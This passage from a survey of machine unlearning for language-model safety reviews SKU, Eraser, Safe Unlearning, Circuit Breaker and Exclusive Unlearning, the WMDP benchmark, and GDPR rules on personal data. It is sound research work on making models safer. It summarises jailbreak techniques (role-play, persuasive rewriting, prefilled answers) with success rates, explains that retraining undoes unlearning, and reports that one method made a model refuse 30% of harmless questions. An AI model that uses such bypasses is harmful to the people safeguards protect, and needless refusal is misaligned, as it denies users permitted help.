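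They presented unlearning as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training models to give answers that people prefer, that needs less computation. After the full RLHF procedure, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 7.5% of new prompts. Gradient ascent with the preservation loss reduced this to 3% and took about 2% of the computing time. The figure was also 3% when they replaced the random answers with the sentence "I can't assist it". This measure doesn't distinguish a model that outputs nonsense from one that declines to answer, and neither result shows what the model knows.

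### Two later attempts to remove the knowledge

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, used the same two data sets but described their target as harmful knowledge. They meant any content that is potentially "unsafe, biased, or inappropriate". Their method, SKU, first makes a copy of the model worse. It trains the copy to give harmful answers, to give harmful answers to the wrong questions, and to depart from the original model on normal questions. Then it subtracts the change from the original:

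$$\theta_u = \theta_o - (\theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta_o)$$

If the bad training raised a parameter from 0.50 to 0.53, subtracting that increase from the original value gives the unlearned model 0.47. The copy is also trained to do badly on normal questions, and the subtraction is meant to reverse that damage too.

SKU reduced Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 57% to 3% on prompts in the forget set, and from 55% to 3.5% on new prompts. Without the mismatched harmful answers, the rate on the forget-set prompts was still 28.5%. Yao and colleagues' method did about as well as SKU on harmful prompts but ruined the answers to normal ones. The perplexity of those answers was above 1,000, compared with about 25 for SKU and 20 for the original model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so a high value indicates text that makes little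 sense. Yao and colleagues had reported that normal answers stayed about as useful as before, but they relied mainly on a program that scores answer quality.

SKU's own test defined harm broadly. GPT-4, the judge, was instructed to count random text as harmful if it contained sensitive words. The test was also easy in one respect, because it included only direct questions and no jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's safeguards.

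In *Eraser*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) were mainly concerned with jailbreaks. They argued that filters and refusal training leave harmful knowledge in the model, where the next attack can reach it. Their forget set paired the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public benchmark, with answers from an uncensored model. They assumed that different answers to the same question have enough in common that unlearning one would affect the others.

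Eraser starts from a version of Llama 2 that already refuses harmful requests. It applies gradient ascent to harmful answers up to a set limit, with random text around each request to imitate a jailbreak. It also trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests and to keep answering questions about the things the harmful answers mention. Lu and colleagues added the training on these questions because gradient ascent alone had removed too much. The original model listed nine uses of potassium nitrate, including food preservation and fertiliser, but after unlearning bomb-making answers it gave only a vague reply about medical and industrial applications.

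Eraser reduced the success rate from 67% to 9% for an attack that rewrites requests persuasively, without lowering the model's average score on seven general benchmarks. Refusal training, which had not included this attack, reduced the rate to 14%. The two methods performed about equally against the three attacks that refusal training had included. Lu and colleagues predicted that Eraser would do better, but the difference is small for the claim that Eraser removes the root of the problem and refusal training doesn't.

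As a control, Lu and colleagues replaced the harmful answers with meaningless random tokens and applied gradient ascent to those. The success rate of AIM, a popular role-play jailbreak, fell from 20% to 5%, even though the model had unlearned nothing harmful. Its general scores also fell by about two points, and they suggest that it had become worse at following any instructions. When they ran the whole of Eraser on random tokens, general performance recovered and the jailbreak's success rate rose back to 19%. The harmful answers were therefore necessary for Eraser's protection, but the model may still have kept the facts in them, especially as Eraser deliberately protects knowledge of the ingredients.

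Later research gives more reason for doubt. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that gradient ascent and a related method can move probability from the unwanted answer to paraphrases that still contain the unwanted knowledge. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) cites experiments in which models could sometimes quickly regain behaviour they had apparently forgotten.

### What remains when only one target is gone

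Refusal training changes how a model tends to respond to harmful requests. A developer trains the model on harmful requests followed by refusals, which makes a refusal the most probable start to its response. But this training hardly covers cases where a harmful answer has already begun.

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, to refuse 100 harmful requests and tested it on another 100. When an attacker supplied the first words of a harmful answer, the model completed it harmfully 88% of the time, compared with 87% without the refusal training. The perplexity of harmful answers was 1.74 after the training and 1.71 before. The model had learned to open with a refusal more often, but it could still continue a harmful answer about as fluently as before.

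Removing only the knowledge would instead leave the model willing to help with harmful requests. A model that had lost a toxin's recipe might invent one, which could injure the person who tried it. It could also help with a correct recipe that the user pasted into the conversation, and it would still write abuse on request. Eraser includes refusals partly because Lu and colleagues think a responsible model should explain why it won't help. Without the refusal component, the role-play jailbreak succeeded 2.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

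Harmful answers and hazardous knowledge need different tests. Counting harmful answers to harmful requests measures the model's disposition to give them, and adding jailbreaks makes this test harder. To measure knowledge, a tester has to ask for the underlying facts in a form the model will answer, as the exam-style questions in the WMDP benchmark do. Yao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues in their work on SKU, and Lu and colleagues all relied on counts of harmful answers.

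### The ripple effect

Zhang and colleagues use the term "ripple effect" for cases where unlearning one kind of harm, such as theft, also makes a model unlearn another, such as bomb-making.

One study randomly split 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark into 100 for training and 100 for testing. It paired each training request with a harmful answer from an uncensored model and a refusal from GPT-4o. The training data also included 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve general performance, but no jailbreaks.

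Zhang and colleagues' own variant of unlearning, Safe Unlearning, makes the harmful answers less probable and also trains refusals. They also tested Circuit Breaker, which changes the numbers the model computes internally for harmful answers until they no longer resemble the originals. The training objective they give for Circuit Breaker has no term for refusals. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the 100 requests that were not in the forget set.

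| Attack on Llama 3.1, new requests | No defence | Refusal training | Safe Unlearning | Circuit Breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten hand-written jailbreaks | 68% | 54% | 1% | 4% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 80% | 69% | 15% | 7% |
| Attacker supplies the first words of the answer | 87% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

These are large effects from 100 examples, and they were similar on a second model, Mistral 7B. However, prompts refined by another model still succeeded 26% of the time against Safe Unlearning there. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effects to the similarity of harmful answers. Disguising a request changes the prompt a lot but the answer very little, so a method that acts on answers doesn't have to anticipate the disguise. When they plotted the model's internal representations, harmful and harmless answers formed separate clusters, even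 without the questions. Harmful answers also share steps. One training answer recommended a fake ID for buying a handgun, and a test answer recommended one for getting a bomb through airport security.

### Lost knowledge or a habit of declining?

A trained habit of refusing can't explain the whole effect. Refusal training on the same requests did much less, and it did nothing against an attacker who supplied the opening words of the answer. Circuit Breaker often produced gibberish instead of a refusal, but it also protected against new requests. After Safe Unlearning, Llama refused 30% of harmless questions designed to sound dangerous, up from 4%, so part of its protection may come from refusing too much. With Circuit Breaker the figure was only 5%, which also suggests that refusal isn't the whole explanation.

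But the evidence for lost knowledge is weak as well. Zhang and colleagues report that in a harmful answer about sabotaging a high-security laboratory, the probability of the opening word "Here" fell from 0.23 to less than one in ten billion. In an answer about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of the same word only fell from 0.934 to 0.928. The model could still produce the word, but had become extremely unlikely to begin a harmful answer with it.

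Facts seem to behave the same way. One answer in the forget set advised people who download pirated files to use a VPN, a service that hides an internet user's address. When asked about a VPN's legal uses after unlearning, the model still explained that it masks the address. Zhang and colleagues asked the model 100 harmless questions on related topics, such as how cash machines or a city's water supply work, and it gave useful answers to 97. They rightly count this as retained benign knowledge, but in the VPN example the model retained the same fact that the harmful answer relied on.

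The perplexity figures suggest that the unlearned model actively avoids harmful answers. After Safe Unlearning, harmful answers to the test requests had a perplexity of about 589,000. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, so uniform random guessing would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Unless a few extreme answers dominate the average, the unlearned model assigned these texts a lower probability than random guessing would. A model that had never learned about bombs would still assign an English sentence about them a far higher probability than a random string. To assign it a lower one, the model must still be able to detect what kind of text it is.

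The most likely explanation is therefore context-dependent suppression, in which the model has learned to break off or derail when its output starts to look like a harmful answer, whatever the topic. This fits Triantafillou and colleagues' interpretation that the model lost the ability to respond harmfully, provided that "ability" doesn't mean knowledge of the underlying facts. The model may also have lost some hazardous details. Asking for the dangerous facts in a harmless-looking form could distinguish suppression from lost knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run that test.

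### Insults, bias and instructions

The phrase "harmful knowledge" also covers output that involves hardly any knowledge. Zhang and colleagues define it as everything needed to create a harmful response, and give as examples a racist joke and the steps to make a bomb. Yao and colleagues' examples of harmful prompts include a request for insults about smelly hair and a question about whether thin or fat people look better.

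For insults, the only sensible target is the model's tendency to produce them. To remove the knowledge behind a slur, a developer would have to remove the word, its meaning and the history that makes it offensive. The model could then no longer recognise the slur when moderating comments on a website. Bias is even harder to treat as knowledge. If a model ranks people differently by nationality, the bias lies in a pattern across many rankings, and each answer may look unobjectionable. Bomb instructions are different because they contain a procedure that somebody might not know.

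Zhang and colleagues found that the ripple effect was weaker for harms that don't involve a procedure. They attacked Llama after Safe Unlearning with 240 requests from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark that sorts risks into 16 categories drawn from regulations and company policies. The defence often failed in categories including discrimination, hate and harm to children, which they attribute to these harms not being tied to explicit knowledge. The failures are also a reason to doubt that the ripple effect is a general tendency to refuse, since that should have covered hate as well. The failures could also have arisen because the forget set contained more step-by-step instructions than hateful remarks.

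Persuasive falsehoods caused a similar problem. One request was for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was inflated. Two versions of this article used different arguments, whereas two answers to a request for a bomb recipe contained much the same steps. Because a writer can invent new arguments for a false claim without limit, there is no fixed body of information to remove.

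Yoon and colleagues class all such goals as policy and accept that developers can often pursue them without access to the training data. Their classification is hard to dispute for insults, since the developer wants the model to understand insults but not use them. For dangerous instructions, the developer must also decide whether the model should have the information at all. The request alone may not be enough to decide this. One of the AIR-Bench failures that Zhang and colleagues describe involved building a chemical sprayer, which could be harmless or dangerous depending on the builder's intent.

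## Where does hazardous knowledge end and useful knowledge begin?

Most of what unlearning researchers call hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. People who develop vaccines need to know how a virus infects cells, and so would someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. A developer who removes hazardous knowledge from a model therefore has to decide how much virology, chemistry or computer security to remove with it. Since 2024, many researchers have adopted the boundary used in a single benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

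### How WMDP turned "hazardous" into a dataset

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted a public test of hazardous knowledge, because the tests that governments and AI companies were using were private and covered only a few scenarios. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and the whole set cost more than $200,000 to develop. (A web page about the project, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157 questions, apparently the number in the first release.)

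In a public test, a good question about the hardest step in making a weapon would help anyone stuck on that step. To avoid this, Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels and took all the WMDP questions from the middle one. The bottom level is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. The middle level is specialist knowledge, such as expert-level virology or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The top level includes instructions for making smallpox and the ability to attack a power grid. Li and colleagues expect a model that loses the middle level to lose the top level too.

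To choose the questions, the experts first described the stages of an attack. In biology these run from planning through designing, building and testing an agent to releasing it, and in cybersecurity from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after a break-in. The experts then wrote questions that an attacker might face at each stage, on subjects that were precursors, neighbours or components of something more dangerous. For example, research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to creating new ones. Some chemistry topics contain both harmless and very dangerous questions, and in those the experts looked for questions near the boundary. For cyberweapons, they concentrated on components with mainly offensive uses. They mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because removing it could hinder people who try to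 prevent attacks.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Li and colleagues dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and had two more experts check each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. They also worked with outside lawyers to check the benchmark against US export controls.

The researchers withheld 122 biosecurity questions in this way, then used them to test whether the public questions were a fair proxy for them. They gave both sets to Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters, before and after unlearning. Zephyr's accuracy was similar on the two sets each time, so unlearning aimed at the middle level had also reduced its knowledge of more dangerous material.

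### What the questions leave undefined

Li and colleagues call the questions they removed from WMDP before publication "sensitive", so in their sense nothing in the published benchmark is sensitive. In their prompt, Liao and colleagues call the items in their WMDP forget set "sensitive and harmful", applying the word to the subject matter of questions that experts had cleared for publication.

WMDP also has no written rule for what belongs in the middle level. Some choices depend on a judgement about what the public needs to know. For example, 228 questions are about research on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this research has great benefits for treatments such as gene therapy, but believe that wide public access to information about it is unlikely to have much value and could do harm. A patient deciding whether to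 have gene therapy might disagree. Li and colleagues also say that the questions about building a biological agent mainly cover knowledge a low-skilled person could easily find online, so secrecy isn't the criterion either.

The forget set for biology adds another arbitrary step. It consists of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, that the experts had used to write the questions, so a paper can be included even if most of it describes routine laboratory work. The retain set for biology leaves out those papers and any others that match a list of keywords.

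The test with the 122 withheld questions shows that scores on public and withheld questions rise and fall together, but it can't show whether the line is in the right place, because a method that erased all of virology would also pass. Something close to that seems to have happened with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the benchmark. After RMU was applied, Zephyr's score on a separate test of introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, and guessing gives 25%. Its score on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%, so the damage was fairly local, but it clearly extended beyond the middle level.

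A high score also doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues note that a model may know the individual facts but be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. They regard a low score as better evidence, because a model that can't answer these questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker.

### Dangerous conclusions from harmless texts

Bogen and colleagues distinguish training data that is harmful in itself or has a high potential for harmful use from latent information. The first category includes intimate images published without consent and the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. A developer who can find such data can delete it. But many dangers come from latent information, and the texts it comes from may be harmless or have important legitimate uses.

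Bogen and colleagues give the example of someone who has mastered a high school chemistry curriculum. That person could derive the formulas of toxic molecules, even though no lesson was about poison. To prevent this by removing data, a developer would have to remove the whole curriculum, which would make the model useless to chemistry students. They add that a formula is not enough to produce a molecule, but that for a sufficiently dangerous substance even the formula might be a risk.

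The example shows a problem with removing precursors. Li and colleagues remove specialist virology because more dangerous knowledge builds on it, but specialist virology builds on general virology, which builds on college biology. Each further removal makes the dangerous knowledge a little harder to reach but also takes away more useful knowledge, and the chain has no natural stopping point. Experts decided where to stop by weighing benefits against risks, and WMDP's three levels reflect that decision.

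Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, explain the difficulty by distinguishing knowledge from capabilities. Knowledge, in their sense, is relatively local, such as a particular fact. A capability combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields, so it is spread more widely through the model's parameters. In their account, the effect of a specific training text is the easiest to remove. General knowledge that many texts convey is harder to remove. Knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts is harder still, as are abilities that combine skills such as reading and reasoning. For those abilities, there may be no training text that a developer could identify as the source.

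A model could therefore lose the listed knowledge and still recover the capability it provided. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model might work out how to exploit software from basic programming concepts, or find a different chemical route to replace one it had unlearned. The likelihood of this must depend on how well the model reasons, so a forget set that was adequate for the models of 2024 may be inadequate for a stronger model trained on the same texts.

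Users can also paste a removed document into the conversation, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never unlearned the material. Bogen and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions such as those in WMDP don't test for this, because they don't allow a longer exchange.

Barez and colleagues propose that unlearning should remove any knowledge or behaviour demonstrated in the forget set and leave performance on unrelated tasks unchanged. A model that unlearns how to make a toxin, for example, should be as good at French grammar as before. The definition doesn't cover harmless tasks that are related to the toxin, such as treating somebody who has been poisoned, and those are the tasks people argue about. Barez and colleagues expect developers to need several rounds of adjustment as they discover new ways in which a harmful capability can appear.

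### The same answer for different people

People who agree on what a model knows could still disagree about how dangerous it is, because an answer helps some users more than others. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who has a recipe for a toxic molecule from another source but doesn't understand it, and the model explains the difficult parts. In another version, the user lacks only one innocuous piece of information, and the model provides it. There would be no reason for a filter to block that answer, or for an expert reviewing the training data to put the information in a forget set.

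The extra help, which researchers often call uplift, can be written as a subtraction, much like the memorisation score:

$$\text{uplift}(u) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid u,\ \text{with the model}] - \Pr[\text{success} \mid u,\ \text{without it}]$$

Here $u$ is a particular user, who in both cases can still use libraries and search engines. Suppose the model explains one detail of a chemical reaction. A beginner can do nothing with it, so the uplift is 0. An expert who already knew the detail also gains 0. For someone who lacked only that detail, the chance of success might rise from 0.05 to 0.40, an uplift of 0.35. (These numbers are invented.) The uplift therefore depends on the user, and it falls to 0 for everybody if the fact is easy to find elsewhere. Bogen and colleagues raise the objection that their user might have found the missing piece with an ordinary search engine, but leave open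 whether existing models provide enough extra help to count as a serious risk.

Another common objection is that the main obstacle to making biological weapons is getting materials and equipment, not knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make these easier to get, and that some knowledge is about how to obtain them. They also argue that knowledge of worse pathogens raises the expected damage even if the other obstacles remain. These are reasons to keep measuring knowledge, but they don't show how much danger a given WMDP score represents. Measuring that danger would require comparing what people can do with and without the model.

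Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A security engineer has to understand how an exploit works to close the hole it uses, and Barez and colleagues warn that a model without this knowledge might fail to recognise similar weaknesses in new code. They add that a model may need some of the removed knowledge to recognise dangerous requests and decline them. Unlearning also reduced Zephyr's score on a computer security test from 65% to 45%.

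Useful and harmful purposes are especially hard to separate in drug design. Bogen and colleagues discuss a system that proposes new molecules as possible medicines. It is partly meant to let people with less expertise do this work, which is also why people worry about it. The system can't determine whether a molecule is safe to swallow, which takes laboratory experiments and clinical trials.

### Drawing the line by topic or by severity

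The simplest approach is to choose a topic and remove whatever belongs to it. Experts can collect papers on the topic without having to judge each sentence. This works best when the topic overlaps little with others. Li and colleagues chose economics, law and physics for their extra unlearning tasks because these subjects were relatively separate from the rest of their test questions. Hazardous topics are harder to separate, as the virology scores show.

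The developer can help separate hazardous from useful knowledge by including examples of what to keep from the same field. Li and colleagues collected retain sets of general biology and general computing but didn't use them, because their method worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead, and admit that the method then couldn't precisely separate the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep. The newer unlearning method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still takes its forget set from the WMDP documents and its retain set from Wikitext.

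Drawing the line by severity would remove only the most dangerous items, such as the structure of the smallpox virus, along with very little useful knowledge. But it would miss latent information, because the texts from which a model could assemble a dangerous conclusion are individually mild. Li and colleagues target the middle level for much the same reason.

Severity also has to be weighed against what else the model would lose. Li and colleagues kept their 408 chemistry questions as a measure of hazard but decided against unlearning chemistry, because they were unsure whether removing the knowledge would do enough good to justify the damage to the model's general abilities. Their benchmark therefore covers hazardous knowledge that they chose not to remove, though many discussions treat "hazardous" and "to be unlearned" as the same thing.

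### A filter needs the same line

A developer can also filter hazardous texts out of the data before training. If the filter caught every relevant text, training on the remaining data, $D \setminus S_{\text{full}}$, would produce the reference model for concept removal. Filtering and unlearning therefore depend on the same definition of hazardous knowledge, but they differ in when the developer applies it and in what happens to texts it misses.

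The WMDP forget set for cybersecurity suggests a workable definition of hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for phrases such as "fuzzing tutorial" and "network sniffing". Fuzzing means feeding a program unexpected inputs to make it fail, and programmers routinely use it to find their own mistakes. They then had a language model, Mixtral, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed instructions on offensive hacking, and accepted only passages that scored 9 or more. Under the instructions they gave Mixtral, a passage qualified only if it gave enough clear detail for someone to carry out an operation. A textbook that discussed the same techniques in general terms didn't qualify.

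This is one of the few explicit definitions of hazardous knowledge, and it is based on procedures rather than topics. A cutoff of 9 suits a forget set because the unlearning method is supposed to generalise from the examples to passages that scored 7. A filter doesn't generalise, so with the same cutoff the model would train on everything that scored below 9. Lowering the cutoff would catch more instructions but also more textbooks, and even a cutoff low enough to remove all of them would leave school chemistry and basic programming.

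Li and colleagues mention two other limits of filtering. People who use a finished model usually have no influence over its training data, and attackers can put hazardous information back by training the model further. Li and colleagues see this as a reason to unlearn just before a company makes a model available, so that the unlearning also covers anything that later training reintroduced. That works only if the company keeps control of the model. When they retrained an unlearned model on the cybersecurity documents, it recovered its performance, so anyone who can download and retrain a model can undo the unlearning.

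### Drawing the line by who gets help

Some thresholds depend on whom a model could help rather than on which facts it provides. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, addressed models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the version that Bogen and colleagues quote, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, counts a model as high risk in this area if it enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat. A model also counts as high risk if it gives meaningfully better help to people with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, and so enables them to create a threat.

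Both conditions concern uplift, one for beginners and one for experts. A model could meet the condition for beginners by patiently explaining well-known methods, even if it contained nothing an expert would call secret. It could meet the condition for experts by making original suggestions that appear in no training text. The same forget set could hardly deal with both, because a developer might have to remove ordinary laboratory advice to limit uplift for beginners, while there may be no text to remove in the case of experts.

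Thresholds of this kind reflect what people fear more closely than a list of topics does, but they classify whole models. A developer who finds that a model crosses the threshold for beginners knows that something has to be done, but not which knowledge made the difference. To write a forget set, the developer would have to trace the help beginners received back to particular answers and decide whether other users have good reasons to need them.

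Unlearning also changes the model for everyone who uses it, so Li and colleagues suggest combining it with structured access. Ordinary users would get the unlearned model, while approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, would get the original under strict rules. The company would have to verify its customers' identities and intentions, as banks do. Access would then depend partly on who is asking, and removing too much knowledge would do less harm, since a virologist could still ask about viruses. Students, and researchers at institutions unknown to the company, would benefit less. The approach also depends on the company running the model itself, because someone who has downloaded both versions can use either.

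### Listing only what to keep

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exclusive Unlearning* that nobody can list every harmful question or anticipate every jailbreak, so a developer should list only what the model has to keep and make it forget everything else.

Their forget set is text that the model itself generates, on the assumption that a model's own output represents what it knows and can do. In a training run they sample four texts at each of 10,000 steps and make them less probable. The loss is the average log-probability that the model gives to its own texts, which works out as

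$$L_{\text{forget}} = \text{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_u) - T \log V$$

Each text has $T$ tokens, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $P_u$ is a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability at every step. Since $T \log V$ is fixed for a given length, reducing the loss brings the model's predictions closer to uniform. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, complete success would give each token a probability of roughly 0.000008. At the same time the model trains normally on the data it should keep, and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

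$$L = \lambda L_{\text{forget}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{retain}}$$

A model with uniform predictions would produce gibberish. Sasaki and colleagues add a check that returns a fixed refusal if the output is close enough to uniform.

They tested two specialised uses, medicine and mathematics, on four small models. For medicine, the retain set was 52,000 medical instructions. They attacked the models with harmful questions placed inside 20 jailbreak prompts from Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the medical results before and after unlearning for one of two similar jailbreak sets. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of school and university subjects.

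| Model and parameters | Medical questions correct | Jailbreaks that succeeded | School arithmetic problems correct | MMLU questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 36.7% → 36.1% | 52.5% → 0.0% | 13.1% → 0.5% | 31.3% → 24.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 42.9% → 44.7% | 18.1% → 0.1% | 18.5% → 0.0% | 39.3% → 29.8% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 33.9% → 35.4% | 14.2% → 0.0% | 42.7% → 1.1% | 34.5% → 24.0% |
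| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 50.6% → 47.5% | 29.2% → 0.3% | 71.3% → 0.4% | 44.2% → 23.1% |

Exclusive Unlearning gives strong protection against jailbreaks. Training the largest model on the medical data alone raised the jailbreak success rate from 29.2% to 45.9%, because specialising a model can weaken its refusals. With the same medical data, Eraser left the rate at 45.1%, and SKU reduced it to 7%. Eraser's results depend heavily on the model, as the rate was only 0.7% on the larger Llama model. Sasaki and colleagues explain Exclusive Unlearning's protection by plotting how the smallest model represents its inputs. A jailbreak makes a harmful request look more like an ordinary one, and methods that forget only harmful requests leave ordinary ones alone, while Exclusive Unlearning forgets them too.

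That is also its drawback, because the largest model could solve 71% of the school arithmetic problems before unlearning and almost none afterwards, and it did no better than guessing on MMLU. Some of this could matter in medicine, since a model assisting a doctor may be unable to work out a dose if it can't do arithmetic, and the medical tests were mostly multiple-choice questions and written advice. The models also didn't have much medical knowledge to lose, since guessing alone would get rather more than a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. GPT-5 judged the written answers and gave the largest model about the same average score as before, but its usefulness score fell from 3.70 to 3.31 out of 5. Most of the other models' average scores improved.

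Sasaki and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for a general assistant. Bogen and colleagues had made a similar point, remarking that a toaster can't design a bioweapon but can't do much besides make toast. Yet the specialised model still needs the broad training that brought in the unwanted knowledge. When Sasaki and colleagues trained a model from scratch on the retain set alone, it failed to learn basic language and scored nearly 0%.

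Much of that knowledge also seems to remain after unlearning. Further training on just 400 ordinary instructions raised the success rate of attacks to about 40%. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the method suppresses harmful capabilities rather than fully erasing them, and they recommend it only for models that nobody will train again.

A list of what to keep also needs a boundary. For a mathematics tutor, that boundary is far from anything dangerous. The method also brought the success rate of attacks close to zero there, and the model did better at mathematics than the original. Medicine includes poisons and infectious diseases, so its boundary is closer to dangerous material. Sasaki and colleagues found that inputs close to the medical data, such as science questions about biology or health, often escaped forgetting. Their harmful questions came from general collections of attacks,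 which the model represented as far from medicine. A question about a toxin worded like a medical exam question would probably be much closer.

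## When is an input sensitive because it concerns a person?

The sentence "Maria Keller lives at 14 Mill Lane" contains no hazardous information. If Maria Keller, an invented person, can demand that a model forget it, that is because the sentence is about her. European data protection law sets out such claims in detail, and it defines "sensitive" much more narrowly than most unlearning researchers do.

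### What European law protects

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data in Article 4 as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being rather than a company. People are identifiable if somebody could work out who they are, directly from a name or indirectly from details such as an identification number, a location or a combination of physical and social characteristics. The information doesn't have to be secret or embarrassing. The European Commission's *What is personal data?* gives names, home addresses and ID card numbers as examples, and limits the term to living people.

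Article 9 of the GDPR singles out some personal data as "special categories", which European lawyers also call sensitive data. They cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify somebody, health, sex life and sexual orientation. An organisation may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has manifestly made the data public.

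| Information | Personal data (Article 4)? | Special category (Article 9)? |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller's home address | Yes | No |
| Her bank balance | Yes | No |
| Her epilepsy | Yes | Yes |
| A living senator's party membership, as given in Wikipedia | Yes | Yes |
| The switchboard number of a large company | No | No |

The list in Article 9 doesn't match everybody's idea of what is private. It includes sexual orientation but not gender identity, as European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* points out. It also leaves out financial and location data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, describes both as highly private in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), and says that using them to develop a model may seriously affect people.

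The right to erasure in Article 17 applies to all personal data, whether or not Article 9 covers it. Maria can have her address erased if the company no longer needs it for the purpose for which it collected it. She can also have it erased if she withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it, if she objects and the company has no overriding reason, or if the company was using it unlawfully. Two further grounds cover data that another law requires the company to erase and data that online services collected from children. (A separate right lets people correct inaccurate data.)

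Article 17 also has exceptions that let a company keep the data as far as it needs to for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, archiving and research that erasure would seriously impair, or legal claims. A hospital may therefore have to keep Maria's diagnosis even though it is sensitive in the legal sense, while a shop has to erase her telephone number, which is not.

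The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment against Meta by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's top court, on data collected in bulk. When a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them at the time, Article 9's prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. Read literally, this would affect almost any large collection of web pages, since some page will mention somebody's illness. Developers can't easily rely on the exception for public data, because the person must have clearly intended to make the information public, and the fact that anyone can open a page doesn't prove that.

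### Does a trained model contain personal data?

People can demand erasure from a model only if it contains personal data. In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a finished model always counts as free of personal data. The EDPB answered in December that it does not always, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even though no parameter can be read as a record about anyone.

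A model counts as anonymous only if the probability of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the probability of obtaining such data by asking it questions, intentionally or not. National authorities have to judge both probabilities case by case, considering every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Some models are designed for a purpose that rules out anonymity, such as one trained on a person's recordings to imitate her voice.

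The EDPB's test considers what people can get out of a model, unlike the retraining reference, which considers the data it was trained on. A model trained on Maria's forum posts could still pass the EDPB's test, as long as nobody could realistically recover anything about her.

The EDPB mentions unlearning only briefly. It suggests that developers could let people report that a model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce the problem, so that the developer can assess unlearning techniques. It also lists output filters and further training, done after the main run, that tries to remove or suppress personal data. It presents these as extra safeguards that may help a developer justify using the data in the first place. It doesn't say that any of them would satisfy a request under Article 17, so the legal question that Bogen and colleagues describe is still unsettled.

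Thorough unlearning could still have a large legal benefit. The EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to running a model that was trained unlawfully but then made anonymous, as long as running it involved no personal data. The earlier violation should not make this later use unlawful. A filter on the developer's website would hardly make a model anonymous if anyone can download it, because users could run it without the filter.

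In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing these rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Under this proposal, European Law Blog explains, the same information could be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each could reasonably identify the person. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would keep the definition in Article 4 and add a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data could still fall outside the GDPR for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

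Critics regard this as a disguised change of definition. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the view of noyb, an Austrian privacy group, that user IDs, IP addresses and social security numbers would regularly fall outside the law. But neither version has become law. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported on 24 November that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its position. The GDPR's definitions therefore remained unchanged at the start of December 2026.

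If the Council's text became law, whether a training document counted as personal data would depend partly on who held it. A hospital could replace its patients' names with codes and give the records to a developer. The records would still be personal data for the hospital, but perhaps not for the developer.

### One diagnosis and three privacy aims

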